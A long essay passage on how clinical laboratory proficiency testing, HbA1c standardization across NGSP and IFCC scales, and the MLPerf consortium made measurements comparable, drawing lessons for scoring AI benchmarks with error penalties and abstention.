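Weather centres calculate their own scores, and the WMO has no penalty for centres that don't submit them. The United States is much stricter with clinical laboratories, which analyse blood and other samples for doctors. In proficiency testing, outside organisations send laboratories samples without disclosing what they contain, grade the answers and report the grades to the government, which can take away a laboratory's right to operate. Proficiency testing began in the 1940s as a private exercise among colleagues, and Congress did not make it a general legal requirement until 1988.

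### From a voluntary survey to federal law

In 1945 F. William Sunderman and other laboratory professionals in Pennsylvania kept finding inaccurate results, so they exchanged samples of serum, the clear part of blood, and compared their answers. The answers were so bad that the state medical society asked for a check of hospital laboratories throughout Pennsylvania, according to WSLH Proficiency Testing's *The Evolution of Clinical Proficiency Testing*. Sunderman led that survey in 1946 and published it with his colleague Belk the next year. *External quality control in laboratory medicine. Progresses and future* (Ricós, Fernández-Calle and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 60 laboratories analysed solutions of nine substances. On average, 35% of the results were satisfactory, about 50% were unsatisfactory and 15% were gross errors.

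In 1949 the College of American Pathologists (CAP), a professional body that Sunderman had helped to found, mailed samples to 650 laboratories for a national survey, and about 500 replied. They had to measure glucose, urea, chloride, calcium and cholesterol, each at two concentrations. The results varied so widely that CAP's board delayed publication until it knew how to improve them. According to CAP's own history, the board also feared people would use the figures against pathologists. Like the password on the WMO's charts, the delay gave participants time to correct mistakes, but it also kept doctors from learning how unreliable their patients' results might be. CAP began offering standard solutions in 1951 and, according to *Seventy-five years of service*, opened its surveys to non-members in 1961.

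Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, started in 1966, and the government wanted standards for the laboratory tests it was now paying for. Brooke, in *Quality Clinical Laboratory Services for the American People*, also credits a 1965 CBS television programme about careless mail-order laboratories. The head of the federal Communicable Disease Center (now the CDC) then told senators that in several studies laboratories had given wrong results in more than 25% of the tests. The senators also had papers from the Pennsylvania survey. The College's board had feared that its own survey would be used in much the same way.

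The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Act of 1967 required a federal licence for laboratories that did business across state lines. Finkel and Rowen (1973), in *Clinical Laboratory Performance Analysis Using Proficiency Test Statistics*, describe the lobbying that narrowed the Act. Doctors who tested only their own patients won an exemption, as did laboratories testing for life insurers. Laboratories in the College's programme could also get an exemption, because the government judged that programme at least as strict as its own. By January 1972 the CDC had licensed 552 of at least 15,000 laboratories in the country.

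The 1988 amendments, known as CLIA, extended federal rules to nearly all laboratories that test human samples for medical purposes, but exempted those that do only simple "waived" tests, such as a basic blood-sugar check. Westgard (2008), in *The Quality of Proficiency Testing*, counted about 193,000 registered laboratories, only 36,000 of which had to take part in proficiency testing.

Congress left the details to the health department, where the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the system and the CDC advises on the science. Laboratories choose among approved organisations, which prepare and grade the tests. There were 13 of these in 2013, including the College. The profession therefore still does much of the testing, but it no longer decides what counts as a pass for tests on the federal list.

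### One round of testing

MLO's *CLIA requirements for proficiency testing*, by CDC scientists, sets out the rules. For most substances a round works like this:

1. The organiser makes a large batch of each sample, typically by turning donated plasma into serum, removing impurities and adding substances to reach the concentrations it wants.
2. It sends five samples to every subscribing laboratory, three times a year. The laboratories know that these are test samples but not what they contain.
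3. Each laboratory analyses them in its normal workload, with its usual staff and no extra repeats, and returns its results by a deadline.
4. The organiser removes outlying results, calculates a target value and marks each answer as acceptable or not, using limits in the federal rules.
5. It sends the scores to the laboratory and to CMS.

A laboratory passes the round if at least four of its five results are acceptable. For blood groups, where a mistake could kill a patient, all five must be right. A laboratory that misses the deadline usually scores zero. One failed round brings no sanction, but two failures in three consecutive rounds lead to an official citation, and CMS can then impose penalties. Staff who read cervical smears are tested individually, and anyone who fails three times must stop reading smears until they pass.

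If fewer than 80% of results fall within the limits, the organiser doesn't grade the sample and every laboratory gets full marks for it. This protects laboratories when a sample is contaminated, but it also excludes samples that are just difficult. *Review of Proficiency Testing Services for Clinical Laboratories in the United States* (Peterson, Hill and colleagues, 2008), written for the CDC, found that organisers tend to avoid very high and very low concentrations, where laboratories are more likely to disagree. An AI benchmark that dropped every question on which models disagreed would likewise lose the questions that best distinguish them.

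### How close a result has to be

Finkel and Rowen give the example of a laboratory that measured cholesterol at 185 mg per 100 ml when the target value was 166.5, an error of 11%. The laboratory fails if the limit is 10% either way, which makes results from 149.9 to 183.2 acceptable, but passes if the limit is 15%.

Organisers can instead measure the error against the spread of other laboratories' results, which gives a z-score:

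z = (result − group average) / standard deviation of the group.

A common limit is a z-score of 3 in either direction. If the group's standard deviation is 8, the cholesterol result has a z-score of 18.5/8 = 2.3 and passes. If the standard deviation is 5, the z-score is 3.7 and the same result fails. A z-score therefore shows whether a laboratory is unusual compared with its group, and a group with widely scattered results gets a lenient limit.

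Somebody has to decide how much error is acceptable, just as somebody has to choose the penalty L for an AI benchmark. Ricós and colleagues report that in the 1990s some European schemes accepted cholesterol results only within 3% of the target, while others allowed 18%, so an 11% error could pass in one scheme and fail in another. American law avoids this by setting the same limits for all approved organisations for the tests on its list.

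Many of those limits are generous. Horowitz and Roberts, in *Proficiency Testing*, list limits of 25% for triglycerides, a type of fat, and 30% for the enzyme alkaline phosphatase. They explain that about 5% of laboratories would fail any given test if the limit were two standard deviations, which seemed too many once failure carried penalties. They think a pass shows only that a laboratory is not an outlier.

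Five samples are also too few to catch a mediocre laboratory reliably. If a laboratory has a 20% chance of getting each sample wrong, and the errors are independent, it will pass 74% of rounds (0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴). A laboratory with a 5% chance of error will fail about 2% of rounds through bad luck, which is a good reason to wait for a second failure before acting. AI benchmarks with thousands of questions can measure error rates much more precisely.

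### The average of one's peers, or a reference method

The target value can come from a reference method, a slow, expensive and highly accurate way of measuring a substance. More often it is the average result of a peer group, meaning the laboratories that use the same equipment or chemicals. Because each peer group has its own average, one sample may have a dozen different targets.

Organisers adopted peer groups because processing changes how a sample behaves. Preservatives, freeze-drying and added substances affect some instruments more than others, a problem known as matrix effects. Horowitz and Roberts show how large these can be with average results from a College survey of vitamin D, in nanograms per millilitre:

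| Peer group | Processed sample | Fresh frozen serum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 119.8 | 23.5 |
| 2 | 97.6 | 25.9 |
| 3 | 51.2 | 30.1 |
| 4 | 55.9 | 26.4 |

Group 1's average was more than twice group 3's on the processed sample, but it was the lowest of the four groups on serum close to a patient's own. If laboratories had been graded against a single target for the processed sample, some would have failed because of differences that would not have affected any patient.

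Peer grading has the opposite weakness, because it can miss an error that the whole group shares. In another College survey, a woman's serum contained 7.4 nanograms of testosterone per decilitre by the reference method. The two largest groups of laboratories, using automated tests that the US regulator had cleared, reported averages of 33.4 and 20.2. A laboratory in the first group that reported 33.4 would have matched its peers exactly, even though its result was more than four times the reference value. The same tests were reasonably accurate on men's samples, which contain far more testosterone.

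In 2003 the College of American Pathologists graded results for one sample of fresh frozen serum against both each laboratory's peer group and a reference method. It told participants that only the peer grade would count for accreditation and that the other was educational. For sodium, three peer groups averaged about 5 to 6 units above the reference value, when the limit was 4. A laboratory that matched one of those averages exactly would have passed against its peers and failed against the reference method. In the three groups, between 48% and 88% of laboratories missed the reference value by more than the limit.

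The College had a fair reason for not penalising them. A laboratory usually buys its instrument, chemicals and calibration materials from one manufacturer, and it can't easily correct an error built into all three. Patients need both the laboratory's work and the manufacturer's products to be right. The peer grade shows whether the laboratory is using the equipment properly, while the comparison with a reference method can show that the manufacturer has a problem to fix.

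The 1988 rules were written in the hope of a national system of reference methods, but MLO reports that it proved impossible. Samples that behave like patients' blood are expensive and scarce. For its 2003 sample, the College had to freeze serum within about eight hours of collection and add nothing to it. To get samples high in one form of vitamin D, it gives large doses to volunteers. Most laboratories take part only because they have to, so Horowitz and Roberts expect them to buy the cheapest samples that satisfy the law. The College nevertheless now grades its test for HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, against a reference method.

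The answer key of an AI benchmark corresponds to a reference method, because it usually doesn't depend on the models being tested. A benchmark that treated the majority answer of leading models as correct would have the same weakness as peer grading, because it would reward any mistake that most of them shared.

### Special treatment of test samples

Proficiency samples are easy to recognise because they often arrive in different containers and with different labels from patient samples, and some are powders that staff must first dissolve. Peterson and colleagues report that before 1988 some laboratories gave these samples to their best analyst, or analysed them several times and reported the average. Averaging four measurements halves the random error, so the scores overstated the precision of patients' results, which came from single measurements. An AI developer could do something similar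 by running each benchmark question many times and submitting the most common answer.

Some laboratories compared results with one another before submitting them. Finkel and Rowen found that others had split the sample and sent part of it to a second laboratory for confirmation. Peer grading is particularly vulnerable to this kind of collusion, although nobody can leak the target value, because it doesn't exist until the laboratories have submitted their results.

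The 1988 law and its regulations banned these practices. Laboratories must treat test samples like patients' samples, except that they may not send them to a laboratory with a different certificate, even one owned by the same company. Staff may not discuss their results with such a laboratory either. Originally, if a laboratory sent a test sample away, it automatically lost its certificate, and its owner and operator faced a two-year ban.

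The ban on sending proficiency samples to other laboratories caught some laboratories that were apparently acting in good faith. A laboratory that normally sent certain patients' samples elsewhere for further tests might do the same with a proficiency sample, since the rules required it to treat the two alike. In 2012 Congress passed the TEST Act, which kept the ban but let officials choose lighter penalties.

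*Performance in Proficiency Testing* (Rej, 1995) suggests how much preparation can raise a score. New York State tested laboratories' measurements of blood acidity and gases with samples sent by post and with samples that inspectors brought on unannounced visits. The average score was 91.6% for the posted samples and 87.6% for the surprise ones. Laboratories expecting a test could recalibrate an instrument or replace a worn part, which is legitimate maintenance but makes the score unrepresentative of their usual work. Rej had also seen staff make mistakes when they departed from their routine to give test samples special treatment.

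Organisers can disguise test samples as patient samples, but that requires a false patient and a doctor's order. Keeping AI test questions secret, as some government institutes do, protects the answers but does not disguise the test.

### Whether laboratories became more accurate

Finkel and Rowen, at the National Bureau of Standards, studied 268 licensed laboratories during the first two years of compulsory testing. They found no meaningful change in average accuracy for any of 13 blood measurements, but laboratories' results generally moved closer together. They averaged errors with their signs, so a result 10% too high cancelled out one 10% too low. If the average stayed the same while the spread narrowed, the typical error must have shrunk. But they had no comparison group without testing, so they couldn't show that the programme caused the improvement.

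A companion study, Finkel and Miller's *A Proficiency Test Assessment of Clinical Laboratory Capability in the United States* (1973), compared about 1,000 laboratories of different kinds. Laboratories licensed under the 1967 Act misidentified 7.6% of bacteria, against 16.5% at other large laboratories. The licensed laboratories did no better in blood chemistry. Finkel and Miller credited the testing programme for the difference in microbiology, but all the laboratories had volunteered, and the licensed ones may have been better from the start.

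Scores rise once testing begins. When New York introduced tests for two hormones, the average score for one of them rose from 80% to 91% in four months, and the number of failing laboratories fell from 19 to 6. Rej attributes this partly to laboratories that improved and partly to laboratories that stopped offering the test. If 10 of 100 laboratories fail and five of those stop offering the test, the failure rate drops from 10% to 5.3% even though no laboratory has improved. Patients may still benefit if their tests go to a better laboratory.

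Fewer failures in proficiency testing may not mean that laboratories have improved. Westgard quotes a 2006 report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, which found that the share of laboratories with no failures rose from about 88% in 1998 to 93% in 2003. CMS took this as a sign of better quality. But among laboratories inspected by the College of American Pathologists, mostly in hospitals, the share with failures rose from 4.1% to 6.8% between 1999 and 2003. The number of laboratories doing only exempt tests also grew by about 33,700 between 1998 and 2004, and some weak laboratories may have switched to these tests because nobody checked them. AI developers can avoid scrutiny even more easily, by no longer publishing their results on a benchmark that makes them look bad.

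Peterson and colleagues concluded that no single study clearly proves that proficiency testing reduces errors on patients' samples. But they cited a College study of repeated failures in which half of the investigations found and corrected a technical problem. They wanted researchers to follow the same laboratories for years, so that laboratories dropping out would not be mistaken for improvement.

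There is better evidence that the scores reflect everyday work. New York's inspectors collected patients' samples that laboratories had already analysed and measured them again by reference methods. For theophylline, an asthma drug, all the laboratories rated substandard in proficiency testing also did poorly on patients' samples, and 94% of those rated acceptable did well. This supports using the scores to find bad laboratories, at least for this drug.

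A laboratory's choice of method seems to affect its results more than most other factors. In 1973 Finkel and Rowen found that the method made a significant difference, but a supervisor's degree and membership of other testing programmes did not. Spanish laboratories' results improved between 1981 and 2018, mainly because they changed methods, according to Ricós and colleagues. Peterson and colleagues note that laboratories use proficiency results to compare methods, and that methods with large errors tend to lose customers unless the manufacturer improves them. Testing can therefore put pressure on manufacturers, even though it doesn't grade them directly.

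### Updating limits that are set in law

The health department issued its list of compulsory tests and limits in 1992, and the list soon became outdated. For example, it did not include troponin, which became a standard blood test for heart attacks. By 2005 the College was monitoring laboratories' grades on 423 measurements, only 97 of which were on the federal list. The College could add tests to its own accreditation requirements without waiting for the government.

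CMS's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022) finally revised both the list and the limits. The agency had proposed the changes in 2019, but the pandemic delayed them. Before choosing new limits, it had testing organisations apply candidate limits to results from past rounds to see how laboratories would have scored. It then gave everyone two years to prepare, until July 2024. AI benchmark owners could run a similar trial in days by re-scoring saved answers under several different penalties.

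A government could make an error penalty for AI compulsory in the same way, but if the size of the penalty took 30 years to revise, it would outlast many generations of models. Peterson and colleagues suggested that the law continue to require laboratories to take part, while an expert body updates the list every year or two. Laboratories that test for pollutants under US environmental rules already worked this way.

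## Blood-sugar tests: how HbA1c results were made comparable

Laboratories measure HbA1c to find out how high a person's blood sugar has been over the past few months. In the early 1990s, two laboratories could report very different results for the same blood. The National Glycohemoglobin Standardization Program (NGSP), an American body that started work in 1996, greatly reduced these differences. It did this mainly by checking the tests' manufacturers, which are far fewer than the laboratories that use the tests.

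Haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. Glucose slowly attaches to it, and HbA1c is haemoglobin with glucose attached at one particular point. Laboratories traditionally report HbA1c as a percentage of all haemoglobin. English and Lenters-Westra explain in *HbA1c method performance* that red cells circulate for about 106 days, so the test reflects average blood glucose over that period, weighted towards the last 30 to 60 days.

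### Treatment targets without a common measure

In 1993 the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, a nine-year study of people with type 1 diabetes, showed that patients with lower HbA1c were less likely to develop complications such as eye and kidney disease, so doctors could now aim for a particular number. According to Little, Rohlfing and Sacks (2011), in *Status of Hemoglobin A1c Measurement and Goals for Improvement*, the American Diabetes Association began recommending targets in 1994, but doctors had trouble using them because results from different tests weren't comparable. *Implementation of the HbA1c IFCC unit from the laboratory to the consumer* (2021), an account from New Zealand, gives the resulting target as 7%, with a change of treatment above 8%.

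MLO's *Hemoglobin A1c testing and diabetes management* reports that before standardization, results on a single sample ranged from 4% to 8.1%. A doctor who saw 4% would have found no sign of diabetes, while a result of 8.1% would have warranted stronger treatment.

Laboratories disagreed partly because they measured different things. Some reported all haemoglobin with glucose attached, and others reported a broader fraction called HbA1. Little (2003), in *Glycated Hemoglobin Standardization*, found that only half of surveyed laboratories reported HbA1c or an equivalent in 1993. Colman, Goodall and colleagues (1997), in *Glycohaemoglobin*, still counted about 20 methods that measured different products and used different units.

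English and Lenters-Westra put the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) between laboratories before 1993 at more than 20%. If laboratories average 7% on a sample, a coefficient of 20% means a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, so about a third of them will report less than 5.6% or more than 8.4%.

The trial also gave everyone a reason to prefer one set of numbers, because a laboratory that matched the trial's measurements could tell a doctor what a result meant for the patient's future health. AI benchmark scores aren't tied to outcomes in this way. A study comparing the harm to users from wrong answers with the harm from declined ones would give leaderboard owners a similar reason to settle on a particular error penalty.

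### The NGSP and its reference laboratories

The American Association for Clinical Chemistry, a professional society, set up a subcommittee on the problem in April 1993. The subcommittee chose the trial's laboratory method, Bio-Rex 70, as a temporary reference. NGSP's *Background* gives two reasons: nobody had yet made a pure HbA1c standard, and the trial's equipment was still running for a second study that followed its patients.

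Researchers had already tried a simpler solution, in which every laboratory would adjust its instrument using the same material with a known value, called a "universal calibrator". This worked for some methods but failed for others because of matrix effects, which also distort results on processed proficiency samples. The subcommittee therefore let each manufacturer choose how to match the trial's results and proposed checking the outcome on fresh blood. It took the idea from an existing programme for cholesterol tests.

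A steering committee heads the NGSP, and the work is divided as follows:

| Part of the network | What it does |
|---|---|
| Central primary reference laboratory | Runs the trial's method and set the original calibration |
| Backup primary laboratories | Run the same method |
| Secondary reference laboratories | Run newer methods matched to the trial's, and compare them with manufacturers' products |
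| Network coordinator, at the University of Missouri | Collects the results |

The central laboratory checks the secondary laboratories every month using ten frozen samples. This gives the trial's scale some protection against drift, although the scale is not based on a pure reference material.

To certify a test, the NGSP compares it with a secondary laboratory's method. Instructions from the NGSP (2024) set out the steps:

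1. The manufacturer or the reference laboratory collects 40 blood samples from patients, with HbA1c values spread between 5% and 10%.
2. The manufacturer measures each sample once, over at least five days, and the reference laboratory measures each one twice.
3. Both send their results directly to the coordinator. Samples that a manufacturer ships to the reference laboratory must not come with its own results.
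4. The test passes if at least 36 of the 40 results are within 5% of the reference laboratory's average. For a sample at 7.0%, this means between 6.65% and 7.35%.
5. The certificate lasts a year and covers only the instrument, chemicals and calibration that the manufacturer used.

Manufacturers have to run the test as a customer would, with supplies and software settings that customers can get. AI leaderboards could adopt a similar rule to stop developers from entering a specially prepared model that the public never uses.

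Forty samples make this a much harder test than the five in a federal proficiency round. If a method has a 20% chance of missing on each sample, and the errors are independent, it will pass about 8% of the time. A laboratory with the same error rate passes 74% of federal rounds.

Certification costs $4,500 per method, which the manufacturer pays to the reference laboratory. The fee is trivial for a company with hundreds of laboratories as customers, but it means the reference laboratory takes money from the company whose product it is checking. The NGSP limits this conflict of interest by having its own administrative staff analyse the data.

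### Why checking a few manufacturers was enough

Since a laboratory usually gets everything it needs for a test from one manufacturer, that company largely determines whether the results are too high or too low. *College of American Pathologists (CAP) GH5 Survey Data* (Rohlfing, 2026) describes a survey in which about 2,540 laboratories measured the same samples. Nearly 2,500 of them used one of 25 listed methods, sold under ten brands, and 536 used Roche's cobas c500 series. If Roche corrects an error in its calibration, all 536 laboratories benefit without having to fix it themselves.

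English and Lenters-Westra warn laboratories against correcting their own results to match a survey. A laboratory that multiplies its results by a factor it devised itself breaks traceability, the documented chain of comparisons that links a patient's result to the reference method. It should take the problem to the manufacturer instead.

Manufacturers do not need certification to sell a method, and in 2002, 3% of laboratories in Little's survey were still using uncertified ones. They still had commercial reasons to seek certification, because the American Diabetes Association recommends certified methods and doctors wanted results they could compare with the association's targets. The NGSP also publishes survey results for each method by brand name and advises laboratories to avoid methods with large errors.

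Rival manufacturers could accept certification more easily than AI developers could accept a new headline score, because every manufacturer can pass but only one model can be first on a leaderboard. To get the same advantage, a benchmark owner could certify that a model's error rate is below a stated limit and leave the ranking to others.

The closest AI equivalent to a shared instrument may be the software that runs and grades benchmarks. If several leaderboards use the same package, its maintainers could add an abstention option and error penalties for all of them at once. The maintainers would still have to persuade each leaderboard to display the new score.

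### How far the results converged

By the end of 2002, Little found, 98% of about 2,000 surveyed laboratories reported HbA1c or an equivalent, up from 50% in 1993, and 97% used a certified method. The College's later surveys, which Rohlfing lists, show the variation between laboratories continuing to fall:

| Period | Variation between laboratories, all methods together |
|---|---|
| Before 1993 | More than 20% |
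| First survey of 2010 | 3.9–4.2% |
| First survey of 2018 | 2.9–3.6% |
| Second survey of 2022 | 2.4–2.6% |
| Second survey of 2026 | 2.5–2.7% |

With a coefficient of variation of 2.5% between laboratories, about two-thirds of them would report between 6.8% and 7.2% for a sample with an HbA1c of 7.0%. There has been little further progress since 2022.

Little and Rohlfing have both served as the NGSP's network coordinator, so they are reporting on their own programme, but the figures come from the College of American Pathologists' survey of working laboratories. The samples are whole blood, which behaves like a patient's, so processing is unlikely to explain the agreement. However, the NGSP's own laboratories set the target values. In a 2021 survey, according to the College, nine of them measured every sample three times on each of two days. The survey would not detect an error shared by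 all nine, although such an error would not affect how well ordinary laboratories agreed with one another.

The improvement in comparability can't all be attributed to the NGSP, because instruments also improved over the same period and no country served as a comparison group. However, better instruments alone would not have put different companies' results on the same scale.

Some differences between instruments still matter to patients. Doctors can diagnose diabetes when HbA1c reaches 6.5%. One sample in the 2026 survey had a reference value of 6.34%. The 205 laboratories using Tosoh's G8 instrument averaged 6.55%, and the 190 using Vitros instruments averaged 6.17%. A patient with that blood could therefore be diagnosed with diabetes if tested on a G8 but not if tested on a Vitros instrument, even though both averages were close enough to the reference value to pass.

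Rohlfing also cautions that a certificate shows a method's best performance. A manufacturer goes through certification with one instrument and one batch of chemicals, while laboratories use many instruments and batches and may not yet have adopted the latest changes. In the 2026 survey, only 69% of laboratories used methods that met the recommended limit of 2.5% variation on all five samples. Certification therefore needs to be combined with checks on laboratories' everyday results.

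Proficiency schemes have the weakest coverage of small instruments that doctors use in their own clinics. English and Lenters-Westra point out that many of these instruments are never enrolled in a scheme because regulators don't require it. Laboratories can recalibrate a large analyser that drifts, but most of the small devices have a calibration fixed at the factory.

### Tightening the limit in stages

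The College first graded each laboratory's HbA1c results against those of its peer group. In 2007 it switched to the NGSP's target values, with a very loose limit that it later tightened. This history comes from a 2024 paper by Genzen and Sacks, two members of the College's clinical chemistry committee. The last column applies each limit to a sample with a target of 7.0%.

| Year | Who set the limit | Limit | Accepted results |
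|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | College | ±15% | 5.95–8.05% |
| 2008 | College | ±12% | 6.16–7.84% |
| 2009 | College | ±10% | 6.30–7.70% |
| 2014 | College | ±6% | 6.58–7.42% |
| 2025 | Federal government | ±8% | 6.44–7.56% |

The date of the 6% limit is slightly uncertain, because a survey report by Little shows it already in use in 2013.

Starting with a wide limit let the College change what it graded against without failing many laboratories at once, and it gave manufacturers time to correct their products. With the 4% variation of 2010, a 6% limit would have failed about 13% of results, even if every method had been right on average. With today's variation it fails about 2%, assuming the results follow a bell curve. Observed pass rates in the latest survey were between 96.8% and 98.8%.

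AI leaderboards could also start with a small error penalty and raise it on a published timetable, but this would ease the change less than it did for HbA1c. Even a penalty of 0.1 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead of o4-mini on SimpleQA. Later increases would also require models to change their behavior, because a model that has learned to answer whenever it is at least 50% confident has to answer differently when the threshold rises to 75%. HbA1c laboratories aim for the same target value under any limit, so their work to meet the 15% limit also helped them meet the 6% limit.

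The federal government didn't regulate HbA1c testing under the original 1988 law because the test was not yet widely used. In 2019 it proposed a limit of 10%. The American Diabetes Association, the American Heart Association and other groups objected that most tests already met the College's 6% limit. The government replied that laboratories did worse in simulations with processed samples, which some approved organisations still used, and that it wanted one limit for all those organisations. It settled on 8%, which took effect on 1 January 2025.

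The College then kept both limits. Its reports grade each result at 8%, the score that goes to the government, and at 6%, and its graphs show both. The 6% grade doesn't go to accreditation agencies, but according to an NGSP notice (2026), laboratories accredited by the College must show evidence of passing at 6% and document what they did about any result outside that limit. A laboratory that reports 7.5% for a sample at 7.0% is off by about 7%, so it passes under federal law but still has to investigate.

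This arrangement separates the minimum that a government can enforce on everyone from the standard that a profession expects of its members. Both grades use the same samples and answers, so producing the second takes little extra work. A government and a leaderboard could similarly apply different error penalties to the same model responses. Genzen and Sacks hope the College will eventually adopt a limit of 5%, which manufacturers already have to meet for certification.

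### Two scales for one substance

The trial's method counted some other substances along with HbA1c, so its results were too high. This flaw became clearer as technology improved. In 1994 the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (IFCC), whose members are laboratory societies, formed a working group to develop a better reference. The group prepared nearly pure HbA1c and in 2002 published a method that measures only that molecule.

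The new method gave results 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower than the NGSP's, according to NGSP's *IFCC Standardization of HbA1c*. *Standardization of HbA1c and Optimal Range of Monitoring* reports that the normal range would therefore have become 3–4%, the treatment target 5%, and the level for changing treatment 6%.

The case for keeping the old scale was that doctors' targets and patients' expectations depended on it. A result of 9% on the old scale would have been about 7.5% on the new one. Unless somebody explained the change, a patient might have thought he had almost reached his 7% target when his blood sugar had not improved. The old scale's bias was also consistent, so doctors could still use the results to predict complications.

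Supporters of the IFCC method argued that a worldwide standard should rest on a defined substance. Japan and Sweden had chosen their own reference methods, which gave still other results. At a 2025 forum for manufacturers, whose proceedings the NGSP published, a presentation of the IFCC's work still described the three national methods as "arbitrarily chosen" and "not specific". European law strengthened the IFCC's case because it requires manufacturers to trace their tests to higher-order reference methods and materials. The NGSP could not offer this traceability because it had no pure material.

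Both sides were right about something different. The IFCC method is the better measurement of HbA1c, while the NGSP scale has the direct link to patients' health. They could keep both advantages because the two sets of results lie almost exactly on a straight line. The two networks compared their measurements and derived what they call the master equation, with both values in per cent:

NGSP = 0.9148 × IFCC + 2.152.

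An IFCC result of 5.3% therefore becomes 0.9148 × 5.3 + 2.152 = 7.0% on the NGSP scale. The NGSP compares its network with the IFCC's twice a year, which would reveal a change in the relationship between the two scales.

The equation made conversion possible, but both scales used percentages, so their results could still be confused. In 2007 the IFCC recommended expressing its results in millimoles of HbA1c per mole of haemoglobin (mmol/mol), or parts per thousand. An IFCC result of 5.3% became 53 mmol/mol, which was hard to mistake for a result on the old scale.

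| Meaning for the patient | NGSP scale | IFCC scale as a percentage | IFCC scale in mmol/mol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of diabetes | 6.5% | 4.8% | 48 |
| Common treatment target | 7.0% | 5.3% | 53 |
| Change of treatment above this level | 8.0% | 6.4% | 64 |

English and Lenters-Westra cite a study that found no change in patients' blood-sugar control after the switch in units. AI leaderboards could take the same precaution with a penalised score, which should have a different name and preferably a different range. Otherwise, if a model's headline score falls from 49 to 36 because the scoring rule has changed, readers may think the model has become worse.

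Some confusion remains because the two scales have different zero points. At a result of 7.0%, the College's 6% limit allows 0.42 percentage points either way. That is about 4.6 mmol/mol, or 8.7% of the equivalent result of 53 mmol/mol. A laboratory that applied a 6% limit to results in mmol/mol would unintentionally be using a much stricter test.

### Who reports which number

The IFCC, the NGSP and the main diabetes associations agreed in a consensus statement that laboratories everywhere should report both the IFCC result in mmol/mol, without decimals, and the NGSP percentage calculated from it, with one decimal. They also recognised the IFCC method as the only reference for standardization. This gave laboratories a reference method that satisfied European law and let doctors keep the figures they knew.

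Instruments now follow the same compromise. According to English and Lenters-Westra, all the major manufacturers calibrate to the IFCC method and use the equation to produce percentages. The chain runs as follows:

1. The IFCC's network, 21 laboratories at the time they wrote, measures pooled blood from patients against the pure material.
2. Manufacturers receive eight of these pools a year and use them to assign values to their own calibration material.
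3. Laboratories adjust their instruments with the manufacturer's material and then measure patients' samples.

Lenters-Westra works at the laboratory that prepares the pools, but she and English acknowledge gaps. Some manufacturers check new batches against their own earlier batches instead of the pools, and many smaller companies don't work with the IFCC directly. An NGSP certificate does not prove direct traceability to the IFCC method.

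Countries have not followed the agreement on dual reporting uniformly:

| Country | Unit in use |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | mmol/mol as the standard clinical unit since June 2011 |
| New Zealand | mmol/mol |
| United States | NGSP percentage |
| Japan | NGSP percentage only, since April 2014 |
| China | NGSP percentage in common use, with mmol/mol recognised as the international unit |

The British date comes from *Measurement of HbA1c in multicentre diabetes trials*, which found that local laboratories usually still recorded both units. *Clinical application guidelines for blood glucose monitoring in China* (2022) accepts either unit because the equation converts one to the other.

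Japan changed scales without adopting the new unit. Its own percentages were about 0.4 points below the NGSP's. In 2010 the Japan Diabetes Society decided to report both, and after roughly four years it dropped the Japanese figures. English and Lenters-Westra call the choice of NGSP percentages a scientific step backwards, but it let Japanese doctors compare their results directly with American results. The international agreement on HbA1c set no date for retiring the old percentage, whereas the WMO meant its overlap between old and new weather scores to be temporary. Manufacturers still have to print both HbA1c numbers in their test leaflets.

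## MLCommons: competing companies setting benchmark rules together

Companies that make computer hardware for AI have agreed on how to measure its speed, without a government telling them to. They did so even though they compete on speed and only one of them can be fastest, whereas all manufacturers of HbA1c tests can earn a certificate. Their benchmark suite, MLPerf, now belongs to MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that has since added AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots.

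### From incomparable claims to a consortium

Before 2018, hardware companies often advertised how fast their machines could train ResNet-50, a popular image-recognition model. In *MLPerf Training Benchmark*, Mattson, Cheng and colleagues (2019) counted at least five variants of ResNet-50 and concluded that the differences made these claims impossible to compare.

Earlier benchmarks had each solved part of the problem. Baidu's DeepBench timed single operations, which showed little about a full training session. Fathom timed whole models without regard to their accuracy. DAWNBench, a contest that ran from November 2017 to April 2018, timed how long a system took to reach a set accuracy. According to *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (2018), its main image task required the right label to be among the model's top five guesses 93% of the time.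 But entrants could change the model and the training method as well as the machine, so a fast result was not necessarily due to the chip.

MLPerf started in 2018. The paper by Mattson and colleagues has authors from Google, Intel, NVIDIA, Facebook, Alibaba and the chip start-up Cerebras, as well as Stanford, Harvard and Berkeley. They modelled MLPerf on two industry consortia from the 1980s that had set benchmarks for servers and databases. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) reports that MLCommons grew out of this community in 2020. It is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the American tax category for trade associations, and its board balances academia, small companies and large ones. By July 2026 it had more than 125 members and partners, according to MLCommons' *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), a letter to an international body that monitors the financial system.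 Its members' joint work also has some legal protection, which PolicyRisk's *AI Alliance Adds Global Players, Ditches Others Quietly* (2026) links to the notices MLCommons sends the US government about who has joined and left.

### How MLPerf makes speeds comparable

Working groups choose the tasks and review the rules before each round. The most important rule sets a quality target. A company can often speed up training by using less precise arithmetic, but the finished model may be less accurate, and the loss sometimes appears only late in training. MLPerf therefore measures the time from when a system first accesses the data until its model reaches a fixed accuracy. ResNet-50 had to classify 74.9% of test images correctly in the first round and 75.9% in the second.

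Training time varies by chance, so companies must submit five runs for image tasks and ten for others. MLPerf drops the fastest and slowest runs and averages the rest. If five runs take 50, 52, 53, 55 and 70 minutes, the 50 and 70 are dropped and the result is 53.3 minutes.

An AI leaderboard could copy this design by setting a maximum error rate and ranking only the models that meet it. With a limit of 25 errors per 100 questions on SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini would qualify and o4-mini would not. Somebody would still have to choose the limit, and a developer whose model was just below it would have little reason to reduce errors further.

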